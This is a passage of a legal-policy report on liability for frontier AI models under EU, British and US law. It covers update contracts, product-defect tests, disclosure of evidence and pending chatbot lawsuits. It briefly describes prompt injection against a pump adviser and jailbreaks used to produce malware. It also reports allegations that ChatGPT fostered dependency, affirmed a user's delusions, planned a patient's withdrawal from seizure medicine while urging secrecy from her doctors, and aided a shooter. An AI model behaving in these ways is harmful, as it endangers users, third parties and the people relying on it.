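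Small operators can gain some bargaining power by buying together or through a software firm that serves hundreds of them. Developers could also publish standard terms for infrastructure customers, so they don't have to answer the same questions from each one. If no supplier will promise notice of faults or allow the operator to switch the AI off, the operator should not use the model in any decision that affects equipment.

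### Fast security fixes and stable equipment

Security rules favour rapid fixes, and a manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary security update may also be liable for the resulting damage. But plant engineers have good reasons to delay installing an update. It can slow a controller's response or break its connection to an older device, and the operator may only be able to install it safely during a planned shutdown.

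The Cyber Resilience Act normally requires products to install security updates automatically by default, but its preamble excludes industrial environments where an automatic update could interfere with operations. The manufacturer must still make the fix available without delay. Where technically feasible, it must also supply security fixes separately from new features, so that customers need not accept new features to get a fix.

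American grid standards require operators of the more important grid systems to check for relevant security patches at least every 35 days. Operators then have another 35 days to install a patch or write a plan for reducing the security risk in some other way, which allows them to delay a risky update.

Security is harder to separate from function in a model. Suppose hidden instructions in a maintenance report can take over the pump adviser. If the model's developer fixes this through further training, the training changes the weights that produce every answer, including the pump settings. If the software firm instead adds a filter that removes such instructions, the model stays the same and the water company has less to retest. A supplier should therefore make urgent fixes outside the model where it can, and save retraining for planned releases.

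The Cyber Resilience Act also pushes customers towards new versions. Once a manufacturer has released a substantially modified version of its software, it may stop fixing vulnerabilities in older versions, provided that their users get the latest version free and don't have to pay to adapt their hardware or software. For a power station, the largest cost may be repeating its safety tests, and it is unclear whether the Act treats that as a cost of adapting.

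The transition rules, however, may discourage suppliers from making major improvements, because these would bring old products under the new rules. Products supplied before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of the Cyber Resilience Act until someone substantially modifies them. The AI Act has a similar grace period for high-risk systems already on the market, which the 2026 reform clarified, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An operator should ask whether a supplier's advice to keep an old version is based on test results or on avoiding the new rules.

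### Pinning, staged rollout and notice

The provider of a hosted model can change it without touching anything at the plant, so the pump adviser on the water company's computers may start giving different advice even though the software installed there hasn't changed. The Cyber Resilience Act's update rules generally don't cover the hosted model, so the operator must rely mainly on its contracts to control such changes.

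| Arrangement | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The product keeps using one dated version of the model until the operator approves another | Known flaws stay in place, and the provider will eventually withdraw the version |
| Staged rollout | The new version first runs beside the old one without affecting equipment, then at one site, then everywhere | It takes time, needs both versions at once and may miss rare conditions |
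| Notice period | The provider announces a change a fixed time before making it | The operator may be unable to test in time, and notice alone gives it no right to refuse |

Pinning gives the most stability, but a contract that pins only the weights still lets the provider change the instructions that accompany each request or the classifiers that block dangerous ones. A new classifier might then block a legitimate question about a valve because it misclassifies the question as a request for help with an attack. The contract should therefore cover the instructions and classifiers too, and allow urgent changes to a misuse classifier only if the provider tells the operator at the same time.

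Models and the infrastructure they serve also have very different lifetimes. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That may be enough for an office assistant, but a plant that shuts down for maintenance once a year would need at least 12 months' notice to be sure of a shutdown in which to replace the model. An operator that runs a licensed copy on its own computers avoids forced withdrawal but must install fixes itself.

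Staged rollout is the only one of these arrangements that can show whether the new version is safe. Suppose the new version at the invented waterworks makes unsafe recommendations 0.3% of the time instead of 0.1%. In one day, the engineers would expect six from the new version and two from the old one, a difference that chance could easily hide. In a week, they would expect 42 and 14, a difference that would be hard to overlook. They would still need recorded data from floods, droughts and sensor failures, because an ordinary week may include none of these.

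The arrangements work best together. The operator pins a version, gets enough notice to test its replacement, and introduces the replacement in stages. The notice period should cover the test and the wait for the next suitable shutdown, so it will differ between a hospital's scheduling software and a power station.

An urgent flaw in the pinned version is the hardest case, because the operator can neither keep using the model safely nor trust an untested replacement. The operator should switch the model off and return to conventional automation until the replacement has been tested. An operator that has practised this can wait for a tested fix, but one that cannot run without the model will have to either keep using the flawed version or install an untested one.

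## How European and British law decide whether a model was defective

Companies can divide a loss between themselves by contract, but Article 15 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive forbids them from using a contract to reduce what they owe a person hurt by a defective product. The article also stops member states from capping compensation by law. A developer's best protection is therefore a product that a court won't find defective.

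In a hypothetical case, a user asks a health app built on a frontier model how much of a painkiller to take. The app recommends ten times the safe dose, and the user suffers liver damage. The user doesn't need to show that anyone was careless, but must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

### Who may claim, and for what

The injured user can sue, as can an heir or an insurer that has taken over the user's rights. An organisation can also sue on behalf of a group if EU or national law allows it. Group claims are useful for software because one fault may cause thousands of people losses too small to justify separate lawsuits. Some countries may also let relatives claim for harm they suffer because of the user's injury.

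The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. The victim can recover material losses such as medical bills and lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

The Directive covers damage to property used partly for work, but not the loss of data used partly for work. Suppose an architect who works from home lets an AI agent tidy up a laptop, and a defect makes the agent wipe the disk. The architect can claim for lost family photographs, but not for building plans or any other files used partly for work. If the agent had ruined the laptop itself, the architect could claim for it despite also using it for work. The architect cannot claim for files that can be restored from a backup at no cost. Legal 500 notes that the Directive drops the old €500 threshold for property damage, so small losses now qualify.

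### The safety that the public is entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a court asks what safety the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what the victim or the developer expected. It considers all the circumstances, including the design, the instructions, reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. The public can expect more safety from a product that is especially likely to hurt people if it fails, such as a life-sustaining medical device.

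Under recital 31 of the Directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so adding "ask your doctor" to every answer would not cure a defect in the health app. Machine engineers likewise put warnings last among safety measures. The developer may also argue that a wrong dose is only information, which is not a product. That argument is weak for an app that people install to calculate doses, because the software has failed at its one task.

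The developer also cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that an answer resulted from training and that no engineer intended it. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour is responsible for the harm that behaviour causes.

The Directive sets no acceptable error rate. If the app answers 10 million dosing questions a year and gets one in 100,000 wrong in a dangerous way, it will give 100 dangerous answers a year. The developer might show that pharmacists make more mistakes. The claimant might reply that ordinary software would have stopped all 100 by rejecting any dose above a fixed maximum. Unlike the law in many American states, the Directive doesn't require a claimant to prove that a safer design was available, but the availability of an obvious, inexpensive check is still persuasive evidence of what the public could expect.

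A product isn't defective merely because a newer or rival one is better. A developer can therefore release a more accurate model without admitting that the previous one was unsafe.

Recital 30 also lets a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The EU's highest court reached a similar result in 2015 for pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. This rule could help people injured by a model, because its answers vary and a victim may never manage to reproduce the dangerous one. Everyone who uses a given version relies on the same weights, but companies that build on the model add their own instructions and filters, so a defect proven in one company's app may not exist in another's.

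### Software that the manufacturer can still update

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, so a hosted model stays within its developer's control until the developer withdraws it.

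Control also affects the defence for undiscoverable defects, which most member states seem likely to keep. To use it, the developer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect from the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. Suppose a researcher shows in March how to make the health app ignore its dose limit, and the app injures someone in June while the developer still controls it. The developer can't use the defence even if none of its staff had read the research. The test depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone.

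This defence is harder to apply to a dangerous ability that nobody had found. A claimant could argue that developers have long known that models behave unexpectedly, but the defence concerns the particular defect, and that general knowledge doesn't make every defect discoverable. It is more useful to ask whether the tests available at the time would have revealed the ability. A developer has a respectable defence if it ran those tests carefully and almost none if it skipped them.

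The Directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates. A customer can't sue merely because a fix is late, but a person injured because it was missing can. The manufacturer is not responsible if it supplied the fix and the product's owner did not install it.

The developer of an open-weight model can't replace downloaded copies, but it should at least publish a corrected version and tell users why they need it. How long this responsibility lasts is unclear. Under a literal reading of the Directive, a company could remain in control of an abandoned model for years just because it can still publish a new version.

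### The model's developer and the company that builds on it

If the model made the health app defective, the injured user can recover full compensation from either the app's maker or the model's developer. Whichever company pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law.

The developer avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or from the app maker's instructions. For example, the developer may have told customers that the model was unsuitable for medical dosing, and the app maker may have used it for dosing anyway, without a dose limit. The defence would be much weaker if the app had supplied the correct dosing table and the model had misread it.

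A manufacturer that uses a small company's software as a component can agree in advance not to recover compensation from that company. This helps a start-up that supplies a specialised model to a large device maker, although the start-up remains liable to the injured person. A frontier developer is far too big to qualify.

### Getting the evidence

Outsiders rarely know how a model was trained or what its developer's tests found. Article 9 therefore requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible. The injured user might ask for the conversation log, the results of dosing tests and earlier complaints about wrong doses. A court can also order the company to compile its existing data into a new document, such as a table of similar complaints, and present it in a form the claimant can understand.

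The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, so a claimant can't demand every message the safety team wrote. The court can also restrict access to trade secrets, for instance by closing a hearing to the public or allowing only redacted documents.

Article 9 also requires the user to disclose evidence, such as medical records, if the app's maker shows that it needs that evidence to counter the claim. The Directive leaves the disclosure of evidence held by third parties to national law, so an injured user who sues only the app's maker may not be able to obtain the model developer's test results. This gives the user a practical reason to sue both companies.

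A court must presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove if certain conditions are met:

| Condition | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | The defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | The defect |
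| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. For the health app, a tenfold overdose looks like an obvious malfunction, much like the Directive's example of an exploding glass bottle. A claim over a subtler fault, such as slightly worse advice for patients with kidney disease, would probably depend on the last row of the table.

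That row matters most for frontier models because Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of technical complexity. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make proof difficult. The Directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage, but the recital contrasts it with the high degree of probability that national courts often require.

A claimant has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that could be liable. This could help the victim of an AI-assisted attack, who may learn which model the attacker used only from a later threat report. A separate ten-year limit runs in the meantime, though it extends to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

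### When the user misuses the model

Under Recital 31, reasonably foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse resulting from a machine operator's loss of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A developer that lets teenagers use its chatbot should therefore expect some of them to confide in it for months, as the 16-year-old ChatGPT user did. A court could treat that as foreseeable use even if the terms of service forbade it. The court could still reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault, though national law determines what counts as fault in a distressed child.

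Crime is a harder case. Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a chatbot and has it write malware. The malware enters a family's home network through a flaw in their router, then wipes the private files on their computer.

If the flaw made the router less safe than the public is entitled to expect, the maker remains fully liable under Article 13, even though the criminal's act also contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives a nearly identical example, in which a third party exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability.

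Article 13 applies only if the chatbot is defective, so it does not decide the claim against the chatbot's developer. Unlike the router, which failed to keep an intruder out, the chatbot wrote malware that worked, and lawyers can read the Directive either way on whether that makes the chatbot defective.

**The chatbot is not defective.** Recital 46 limits reasonably foreseeable use to use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Writing malware to attack strangers is predictable but unlawful. Recital 31 describes misuse that is careless or childish, not malicious. On this reading, the law treats a chatbot like a kitchen knife, whose maker does not compensate the victims of a stabbing. Strict liability would otherwise make developers compensate victims of crime, even when no reasonable safeguard would have stopped it. Parliament and the member states gave regulators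 the job of preventing large-scale misuse under the AI Act, and they said nothing in the Directive about compensating its victims.

**The chatbot may be defective.** The word "lawful" appears in a recital about the presumption for obvious malfunctions, not in Article 7. Article 7 requires a court to consider all circumstances, not only foreseeable use, and it protects the public as well as the product's users. Unlike a knife maker, who loses control of the knife once it is sold, the provider of a hosted chatbot processes every request and can change its safeguards overnight. Many developers also advertise those safeguards, and how a company presents a product affects the safety people can expect. If the public is entitled to expect a chatbot to refuse such requests, someone who jailbreaks it is a third party exploiting a weakness, and Article 13 applies as it does to the router.

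The reply about recital 46 also has a weakness, because Article 7 and the presumption both use the phrase "reasonably foreseeable use" and a court would normally give it the same meaning in both. The wide wording of Article 7 still leaves room for the claim. The better view is that the failure of a specific safeguard can be a defect, but an ability to write code that criminals find useful is not. A developer that left a widely published jailbreak working for three weeks would have serious difficulty defending a claim. But it would have a good answer if someone bypassed its safeguards with a new method after months of expert effort, because the public isn't entitled to expect perfect protection. No court has yet ruled on this under the new Directive.

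The family must also show that the defect caused the loss. The criminal might have written the malware without the chatbot, and the developer's own tests may bear on this. In the novice trial described earlier, the threshold was ten more successful attacks among 100 people using the model than among 100 using only a search engine. The same difference can lead to opposite conclusions in court:

- If 5 people succeed with the search engine and 15 with the model, the model accounts for 10 of the 15 successes, or 67%.
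- If 20 succeed with the search engine and 30 with the model, it accounts for 10 of the 30, or 33%.

This assumes that the model never hinders someone who would have succeeded anyway. The first result makes it likely that a successful attacker would have failed without the model's help, but the second does not. A real criminal may be more skilled than the novices in the trial, or may have had another model available, but the figures would still be among the best evidence either side could obtain.

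Companies can't claim under the Directive, and neither can people who have lost only money, so the question of criminal misuse matters most when an attack injures people or destroys their private property and files.

### Whether breaking an AI rule proves a defect

A claimant may benefit from the presumption of defect by showing that the product does not meet a mandatory product safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

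| Rule | Mandatory | Product safety requirement | Meant to prevent this damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Very probably | Yes, if an inaccurate or unreliable system injures someone |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes | Disputed | Perhaps, if the injury is part of a large-scale harm |
| AI Act, marking of AI output | Yes | Doubtful | No, because marking is meant to prevent deception |
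| Cyber Resilience Act, design requirements | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, where they affect safety | Yes, if an attacker exploited the weakness |
| Code of Practice | No | No | The question does not arise |

The presumption is hardest to apply to the duties for models with systemic risk. A claimant would argue that the AI Act aims to protect health and safety, and that a provider must reduce dangers arising from its model. The developer would reply that the presumption applies when "the product" breaks a requirement, whereas many of these duties concern the provider's conduct. Filing an incident report late breaks the law but does not show whether the model is safe, while failing to reduce a known risk is closer to a fault in the product itself.

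The purpose of these duties also matters. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by its ability to spread on a large scale. If the malware wiped 100,000 home computers, each family could argue that it suffered the kind of harm the duties were meant to prevent. That argument would be much weaker for a woman whose former husband used the chatbot to attack her computer alone.

The Cyber Resilience Act's safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements count as product safety requirements under Article 7 of the Directive. The presumption still requires a link between the breached requirement and the damage. A claimant could rely on a missing security update if an attacker took over the device, but not if the device caused injury by giving bad advice on its own. NIS2 imposes duties on organisations, not products, so a breach of it should not trigger the presumption.

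If EU or national law requires a product to log its operation and the product can't, recital 46 of the Product Liability Directive treats this as a breach that also leads to a presumption of defect. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, so a developer that leaves logging out of such a system to save storage may later have to prove that the product was safe and lack the evidence to do it.

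A claimant may not need the presumption. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. If a product breaks a genuine safety requirement, the claimant can argue that it is defective, not just presumed to be, which leaves the developer less to rebut.

A court must take a recall or a regulator's order into account, but neither creates a presumption of defect by itself. The breach that led to the order can create one, so a published decision by the AI Office would help claimants even if a national court did not have to follow it.

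The Code of Practice is voluntary, so breaching it does not trigger the presumption. A breach can still count as evidence, because a claimant can argue that the signatory's public commitments on managing certain risks raised the level of safety people were entitled to expect. The same facts may also show a breach of the AI Act.

### What compliance proves

A product can meet every legal requirement and still be defective. Compliance is a complete defence only if the requirement itself caused the defect, for example by forcing the manufacturer to remove a protective feature. The AI Act's main duties let developers choose their own designs, so this defence will rarely help them.

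Compliance still has some value because it denies the claimant one route to a presumption and helps the court judge how much safety the public could expect. Its weight depends on how closely the rule matches the hazard. If the health app's developer showed that it had followed the Code perfectly when testing whether the model helps people attack water utilities, that evidence would be irrelevant to a claim about an overdose. Evidence that it followed a recognised medical standard for checking doses would be much more persuasive.

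### The danger of an honest risk record

Developers worry that frank safety records will help the people who sue them. Suppose an engineer writes, "The model sometimes confuses milligrams and micrograms. A dose limit would catch this but would delay the launch by a month." If the company launches without the limit and someone takes an overdose as a result, the note would be very strong evidence for the claimant. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise engineers to write less.

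That advice is risky because the court will presume that the app was defective if the company has the document and doesn't disclose it when Article 9 requires it to.

The presumption helps a victim less when the company never wrote the risk down, because a defendant has to disclose only evidence at its disposal. A court can order the company to compile existing information, but it can't order it to produce a safety assessment that nobody made. But the AI Act requires much of this documentation anyway, and a company without it will have little evidence to rebut a presumption that the victim gets by another route. The company also can't rely on its own ignorance for the defence for undiscoverable defects, because that defence depends on what anyone could have known.

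An honest record does a company less harm under strict liability than in a negligence case, because the claimant doesn't have to prove that the company knew of the danger. The engineer's note mainly shows that the danger existed and that a fix was available. The record can also support the defence. If the company considered a dose limit, found that it would block correct doses for some cancer patients, and built a better check instead, a record of this can help the court see why people could reasonably expect that design.

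The worst record is one that describes a danger but not what the developer decided to do about it. A developer should end every entry with a decision, the reasons for it and the name of the person who made it. Lawyers can keep their own legal advice confidential, but sending ordinary test results through the legal department is unlikely to make the results privileged and may keep them from the engineers who need them.

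Some records, such as a list of jailbreaks that still work, would help criminals if they became public in a trial. The court can protect such a list if it counts as a trade secret, and must in any case consider the parties' interest in confidentiality. A developer should ask for restricted access instead of refusing disclosure.

### Software under British law today

In Great Britain, the injured user of the health app would find it much harder to win. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as "any goods or electricity". Lewis Silkin's *Law Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026) explains that this definition leaves out many digital systems. Software can count if it is part of a physical product, so the same model could be subject to strict liability inside a medicine dispenser but not in an app.

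Courts also assess whether a product was defective when it was supplied. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) raises the concern that a defect in new technology may emerge later and leave the victim with no claim. This is a problem when a provider changes a hosted model every few months.

The user of a standalone app must usually rely on a contract or prove negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, thinks these existing rules are adequate for AI. Its legal statement is not binding, but English judges may find it persuasive. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce expects careless users of AI to be liable for foreseeable harm, and developers of narrow, specialised applications often to owe a duty of care. Developers of general-purpose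 models will generally be less likely to be liable if the harm comes from a use that was unforeseeable or that another company failed to test properly.

On that view, the maker of the health app is the obvious defendant, and the model's developer has a good chance of avoiding liability. Under the Directive, by contrast, the user could recover full compensation from the developer if the model was defective, however poor the app maker's testing was.

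The statement offers less guidance on crime because it covers only harm that nobody intended. English law does not generally require a company to protect strangers from other people's crimes, but it makes exceptions, including for someone who creates a source of danger. Mondaq's *AI Liability* reports that the Taskforce thinks developers could be liable on this ground. A victim of misuse could try to extend the argument to a provider that released a model with safeguards it knew to be broken. *AI Liability* also reports that supplying software updates could help show that an application's developer had assumed a duty of care. This is awkward because a developer may then avoid the duty by abandoning its product instead of keeping it safe.

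APIL, an association of lawyers who act for injured people, criticised a draft of the statement for saying that AI was not expected to complicate product liability cases. The draft gave the example of a fridge that catches fire, where the exact cause doesn't matter. APIL replied that AI makes it harder to identify the right defendant. The comparison also works poorly for a health app, because it may take an expert to see that a dose is wrong, while anyone can see that a burning fridge is unsafe.

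### The Law Commission's proposals

The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposals of October 2026 would bring software and AI systems under strict liability, no matter how a company supplies them. According to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026), the Commission is also asking whether AI *models* should be products. An explicit answer would settle, for Britain, the question about bare weights that the EU Directive leaves open.

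The Commission would keep the test of what people are generally entitled to expect but add principles for applying it. A product could be defective if its maker could reasonably have removed or materially reduced a risk without compromising the product's benefits. This principle would fit the missing dose limit exactly. It might also help victims of crime because, unlike another proposed principle, it does not refer to how a person could reasonably be expected to use the product. The family with the wiped computer could argue that fixing a published jailbreak would have reduced the risk at little cost.

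Another principle concerns products that, when supplied, were materially more dangerous than others then available with comparable or greater benefits. This is stricter than the Directive, under which a better product on the market does not by itself make a product defective. If three health apps had dose limits and a fourth did not, a British claimant could rely directly on that comparison. A frontier model developer would therefore have to keep track of its competitors' safeguards.

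Courts would also consider cybersecurity guidance, codes of practice, and how far a producer used its continuing control over a product to deal with a danger. Voluntary commitments would therefore be an explicit factor in British law, while a claimant in the EU has to raise them as part of "all circumstances".

The most original proposal applies when proof is exceptionally difficult. The claimant would need an arguable case based on facts that are not fanciful. The defendant could then accept the alleged defect and pay reduced damages, or contest it and bear the burden of disproving it. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) puts the reduced sum at 50% of damages, while Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* describes 50% as an adjustable starting point.

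Suppose the damages would be £200,000 and contesting the defect would cost the developer another £40,000 whether it wins or loses. Accepting the defect costs half the damages, or £100,000. Contesting it costs an average of £40,000 plus *p* × £200,000, where *p* is the developer's chance of losing, so contesting is cheaper only if *p* is below 30%. A developer with thorough safety records might be confident enough to contest the defect, while one without them would do better to pay half. The proposal could therefore reward good records more directly than the Directive does. It might also lead some developers to pay for defects that never existed, because contesting them would cost too much.

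Legal 500 describes several other differences from the EU rules:

| Subject | EU Directive | Law Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Causal link | The court presumes it in some cases | No presumption, though the Commission asks for views |
| Property used for both work and private life | Full compensation | Compensation for the private share |
| Data used for both | No compensation | Compensation for the private share |
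| Digital services that a product depends on | Can count as components | Not products, because the victim can sue the product's maker |
| Psychological harm | Medically recognised harm qualifies | Harm qualifies if it follows from physical injury or the risk of it, or is an illness that a person of ordinary resilience might develop |

The lack of a presumption about causation could matter more than any of the others. Even if the health app's developer admitted the defect, the user would have to prove that the bad advice caused the overdose. The family with the wiped computer would have to prove that the criminal needed the chatbot's help.

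## How American courts treat design defects and crimes committed with a model

State law governs most product liability claims in the United States, so the injured user of the health app could win in one state and lose in another on the same facts. A jury usually hears the case. Businesses can also sue, which the EU Directive does not allow, but most states do not let them recover purely financial losses through product liability.

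### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. A design that results in a tenfold overdose easily fails this test. The parents of the 16-year-old ChatGPT user rely on the test in *Raine v. OpenAI*, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

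The consumer expectations test works badly where ordinary people have no settled expectations, so California's courts use it only for failures that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Few users could say, for example, how long a chatbot should withstand an expert's attempts to jailbreak it.

The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. The best-known version is in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law. Under this version, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design. For the health app, the alternative design is the dose limit that would have delayed the launch by a month.

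States combine the tests differently. In California, a claimant can use either one. If a California claimant uses the risk-utility test and shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Texas requires claimants to prove that there was a safer alternative, but Florida's Supreme Court refused to require this in 2015.

Claimants suing AI companies plead both tests. Defence lawyers writing on Mondaq expect the cases to depend on evidence of feasible alternative designs. The claimants have proposed several, including firm refusals on self-harm and ending the conversation in a crisis.

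### Putting a price on a safeguard

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of enabling an attack that causes a $5 billion loss, and a safeguard would cost $20 million a year. If the safeguard cuts the chance to 0.4%, it saves $30 million in expected loss:

(0.01 − 0.004) × $5 billion = $30 million

A developer that left out the safeguard would have trouble defending the design. If the safeguard cuts the chance by only 0.3 percentage points, it saves $15 million, and leaving it out becomes easier to defend. The break-even point is a cut of 0.4 points.

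Courts rarely have numbers like these because catastrophic misuse is rare. If the yearly risk of an attack were 1%, there would be a 90% chance of ten years without one. If the risk were 0.4%, the chance would be 96%, so ten years without an attack hardly helps to distinguish the two risks. Laboratory tests can measure how many attempts a safeguard blocks, but not how many of the blocked attackers would have switched to another model.

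The cost is uncertain too, because it includes the legitimate work the safeguard blocks. If customers lost $12 million of work a year, the full cost would be $32 million, and even the larger reduction would not justify the safeguard.

Companies also have a reason to avoid putting the calculation in writing. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford after hearing evidence that the company had known of inexpensive fixes for the Pinto's fuel tank. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million, but the case still makes lawyers nervous about any memo that puts a dollar value on injuries.

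Claimants therefore tend to argue from comparisons. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day schedule for stopping her seizure medicine and urged her to hide it from her doctors. OpenAI's published rules forbid its models to reproduce copyrighted text, whatever the user wants, but give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. The parents argue that this shows OpenAI knew how to build the limit their daughter needed.

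This is good evidence that a firm limit was feasible, but it does not show that banning all medication advice would do more good than harm, since OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. The parents would have a stronger case for a narrower alternative, such as refusing to plan a patient's withdrawal from a seizure drug. OpenAI has not yet answered the complaint in court but points out that it has since withdrawn the model.

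### The cases and their latest rulings

The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a tracker of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Most of the claims below about chatbots' role in deaths are allegations.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother alleged that chatbots on the Character.AI app contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The twelve suits in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) make similar allegations against OpenAI. The lawyers who sought to coordinate the suits claimed that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to foster dependency through features such as persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and routine affirmation of users' emotions. A typical later complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), brings claims in strict liability and in negligence,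 both for the product's design and for failure to warn.

One of the twelve suits concerns a victim who was not the user. According to Legal Newsline, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The mother's estate is suing in the state court, and the son's estate is suing separately in federal court.

Several suits concern the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University (FSU), which killed two people. The family of one victim, Tiru Chabba, alleges that the accused gunman exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, and that it told him how to operate his weapons and when the campus would be busiest (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*). A survivor sued OpenAI in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus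 attack*).

Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, each filing in their own state's courts on 14 October 2026. According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), the attorneys general accuse the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. An attorney general who proves misleading marketing can often obtain penalties under state consumer law without proving that the chatbot caused a particular person's injury, which is the hardest part of a private claim.

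The closest case to reach a verdict involves social media. In the first of thousands of coordinated claims in California, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor.

| Case | Court | Ruling | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Federal, Middle District of Florida | May 2025: the judge let the design and warning claims proceed | The parties settled |
| ChatGPT cases | San Francisco Superior Court | February 2026: a judge coordinated the cases and paused them until a trial judge took over, without deciding whether ChatGPT was defective | October 2026: lawyers filed three more suits that they expect to join |
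| Soelberg's estate (*Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*) | Federal, Northern District of California | April 2026: the suit can continue alongside the state case | The April ruling |
| FSU shooting suits | Federal, Florida | None reported on the motions to dismiss | November 2026: OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended suits |
| Attorneys general | Eight state courts | None reported | October 2026: the suits began |
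| Social media | California Superior Court | June 2026: the judge upheld the verdict | Meta said it expected to win on appeal |

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that the Restatement defines a product as "tangible" personal property. OpenAI can also argue that ChatGPT is a service, since it writes a new answer for each user as a human adviser would, and that strict product liability does not normally apply to services. The company called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the coordinated cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Field (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI told the court in three of the FSU suits that ChatGPT could not be a product, much less a defective one.

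Claimants answer that OpenAI supplies the same software to hundreds of millions of people and chose its features in advance. No professional exercises judgement in each conversation, as a doctor or lawyer would. The Restatement also covers intangible things if people distribute and use them much like tangible goods.

Both sides can cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 case about mushroom hunters who fell seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia. The federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one.

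Lawyers disagree about what *Garcia* decided. National Law Review reports that the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims focused on its design features, while defence lawyers writing on Mondaq describe the question as still open. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because Judge Anne Conway accepted the product liability claims only at a preliminary stage, and the case settled before she reached the merits. She accepted them as claims about defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it.

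The distinction helps claimants who can identify a missing feature, such as age checks or a way to alert a human reviewer. It also fits a complete consumer app better than a model on its own.

A developer that persuades a court its model is not a product can still be liable for negligence, which applies to services as well as products. In the social media litigation, the California court rejected strict product liability in 2023 but let the negligence claims go to trial. The verdict therefore supports claims about careless design without deciding whether an app is a product.

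### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It has protected social media companies from many claims over users' posts.

An AI developer could invoke Section 230 by arguing that its model draws everything it writes from other people's texts. This argument is hard to sustain when the model composes a new answer, as an article on Mondaq about the social media verdict explains. It would be more plausible if a chatbot quoted someone else's web page word for word. According to the same article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared to distance generative AI from broad reliance on Section 230 when he testified to the Senate in 2023.

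Section 230 has not always protected a platform's design, even where users wrote the content. In the June order, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed the claimant "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". In February, another Californian judge tentatively rejected TikTok's Section 230 defence against the state's claims about addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

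### The First Amendment

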